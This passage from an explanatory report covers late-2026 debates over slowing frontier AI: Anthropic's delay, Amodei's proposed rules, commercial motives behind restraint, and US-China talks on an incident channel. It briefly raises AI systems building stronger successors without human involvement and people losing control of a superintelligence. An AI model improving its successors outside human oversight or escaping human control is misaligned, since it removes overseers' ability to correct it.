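How much ground a company loses by such a delay depends on who else slows down. If every American company had waited six weeks and Chinese developers had not, the wait would have used up 12 to 23 percent of the six-to-twelve-month lead that the Pentagon's research chief described in May. That is a real loss, but a small one for anyone who thinks the next model could be dangerous. But Anthropic waited alone, and its closest competitors are American.

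Researchers at OpenAI said that without common rules, careful companies would lose to those that ignored the risks, according to UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, a longer Chinese version of the same article. One would expect this from companies that would restrain themselves if they trusted their rivals to do so too. Unlike governments, companies also face competition law, which may treat an agreement to slow down together as a cartel. OpenAI had asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal.

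Amodei now wants a law instead. He proposes risk assessments before each training run, compulsory outside testing, employee-level access for evaluators, limits on the pace of the most capable models, and a "speed limit" to prevent AI systems from building stronger successors without human involvement. For about 60 to 90 days, companies could not use a much more capable new model to improve the next one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. As of early December, Amodei's principles were still only a proposal.

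Appeals for restraint can also serve commercial interests. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from smaller competitors. The journalist Reed Albergotti thinks a slowdown would suit the leading laboratories because each new model costs so much more than the last. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until he resigned in November, disagreed with the calls to slow down. Fewer new models would mean fewer orders for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day its delay was announced, though an index provider also added the company and a broker recommended the shares that day.

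Alexandr Wang, who had promoted the race in 2025, also changed his tone. In November 2026, when he was Meta's chief AI officer, he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than themselves (VOA). He wanted researchers to leave the "default path". It was too early to judge the essay's effect on Meta.

### What the US–China dialogue had produced by December

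Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, before any of these appeals. The employees' letter came two months later, so it can't have been the cause. Officials from the two governments started discussing an emergency channel that spring, after Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model so good at breaking into computer systems that the company withheld it from the public. Both governments seem to have reacted to what Mythos could do.

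Progress after that was slow. American and Chinese teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Later that month the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (Sputnik, 2026) quoted Bessent as saying that the dialogue existed and that the two countries were setting up a direct channel for warnings about serious incidents. A week later The Straits Times reported that the two countries had agreed in principle to explore such a channel and that its scope was still unclear. Neither government seems to have announced a formal round of talks by early December.

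Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed never to let AI take major military action without human involvement, but VOA found no such agreement in any written statement from the meeting. Xi did say publicly that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

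American leaders kept describing AI as a race during their talks with China. After the summit, Trump said that both countries wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but also that "whoever wins SI wins", using his administration's abbreviation for super intelligence (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). Bessent saw no contradiction, because he thought the United States could stay ahead and still agree with China on human control of weapons. Military plans also continued, and five days after the September announcement Pete Hegseth said he would create a new command for autonomous warfare.

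The two governments have talked despite the race claims, but the talks have not yet slowed AI development in either country. A channel for telling each other about AI incidents would not limit either country's AI programme, even if it worked perfectly. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to share.
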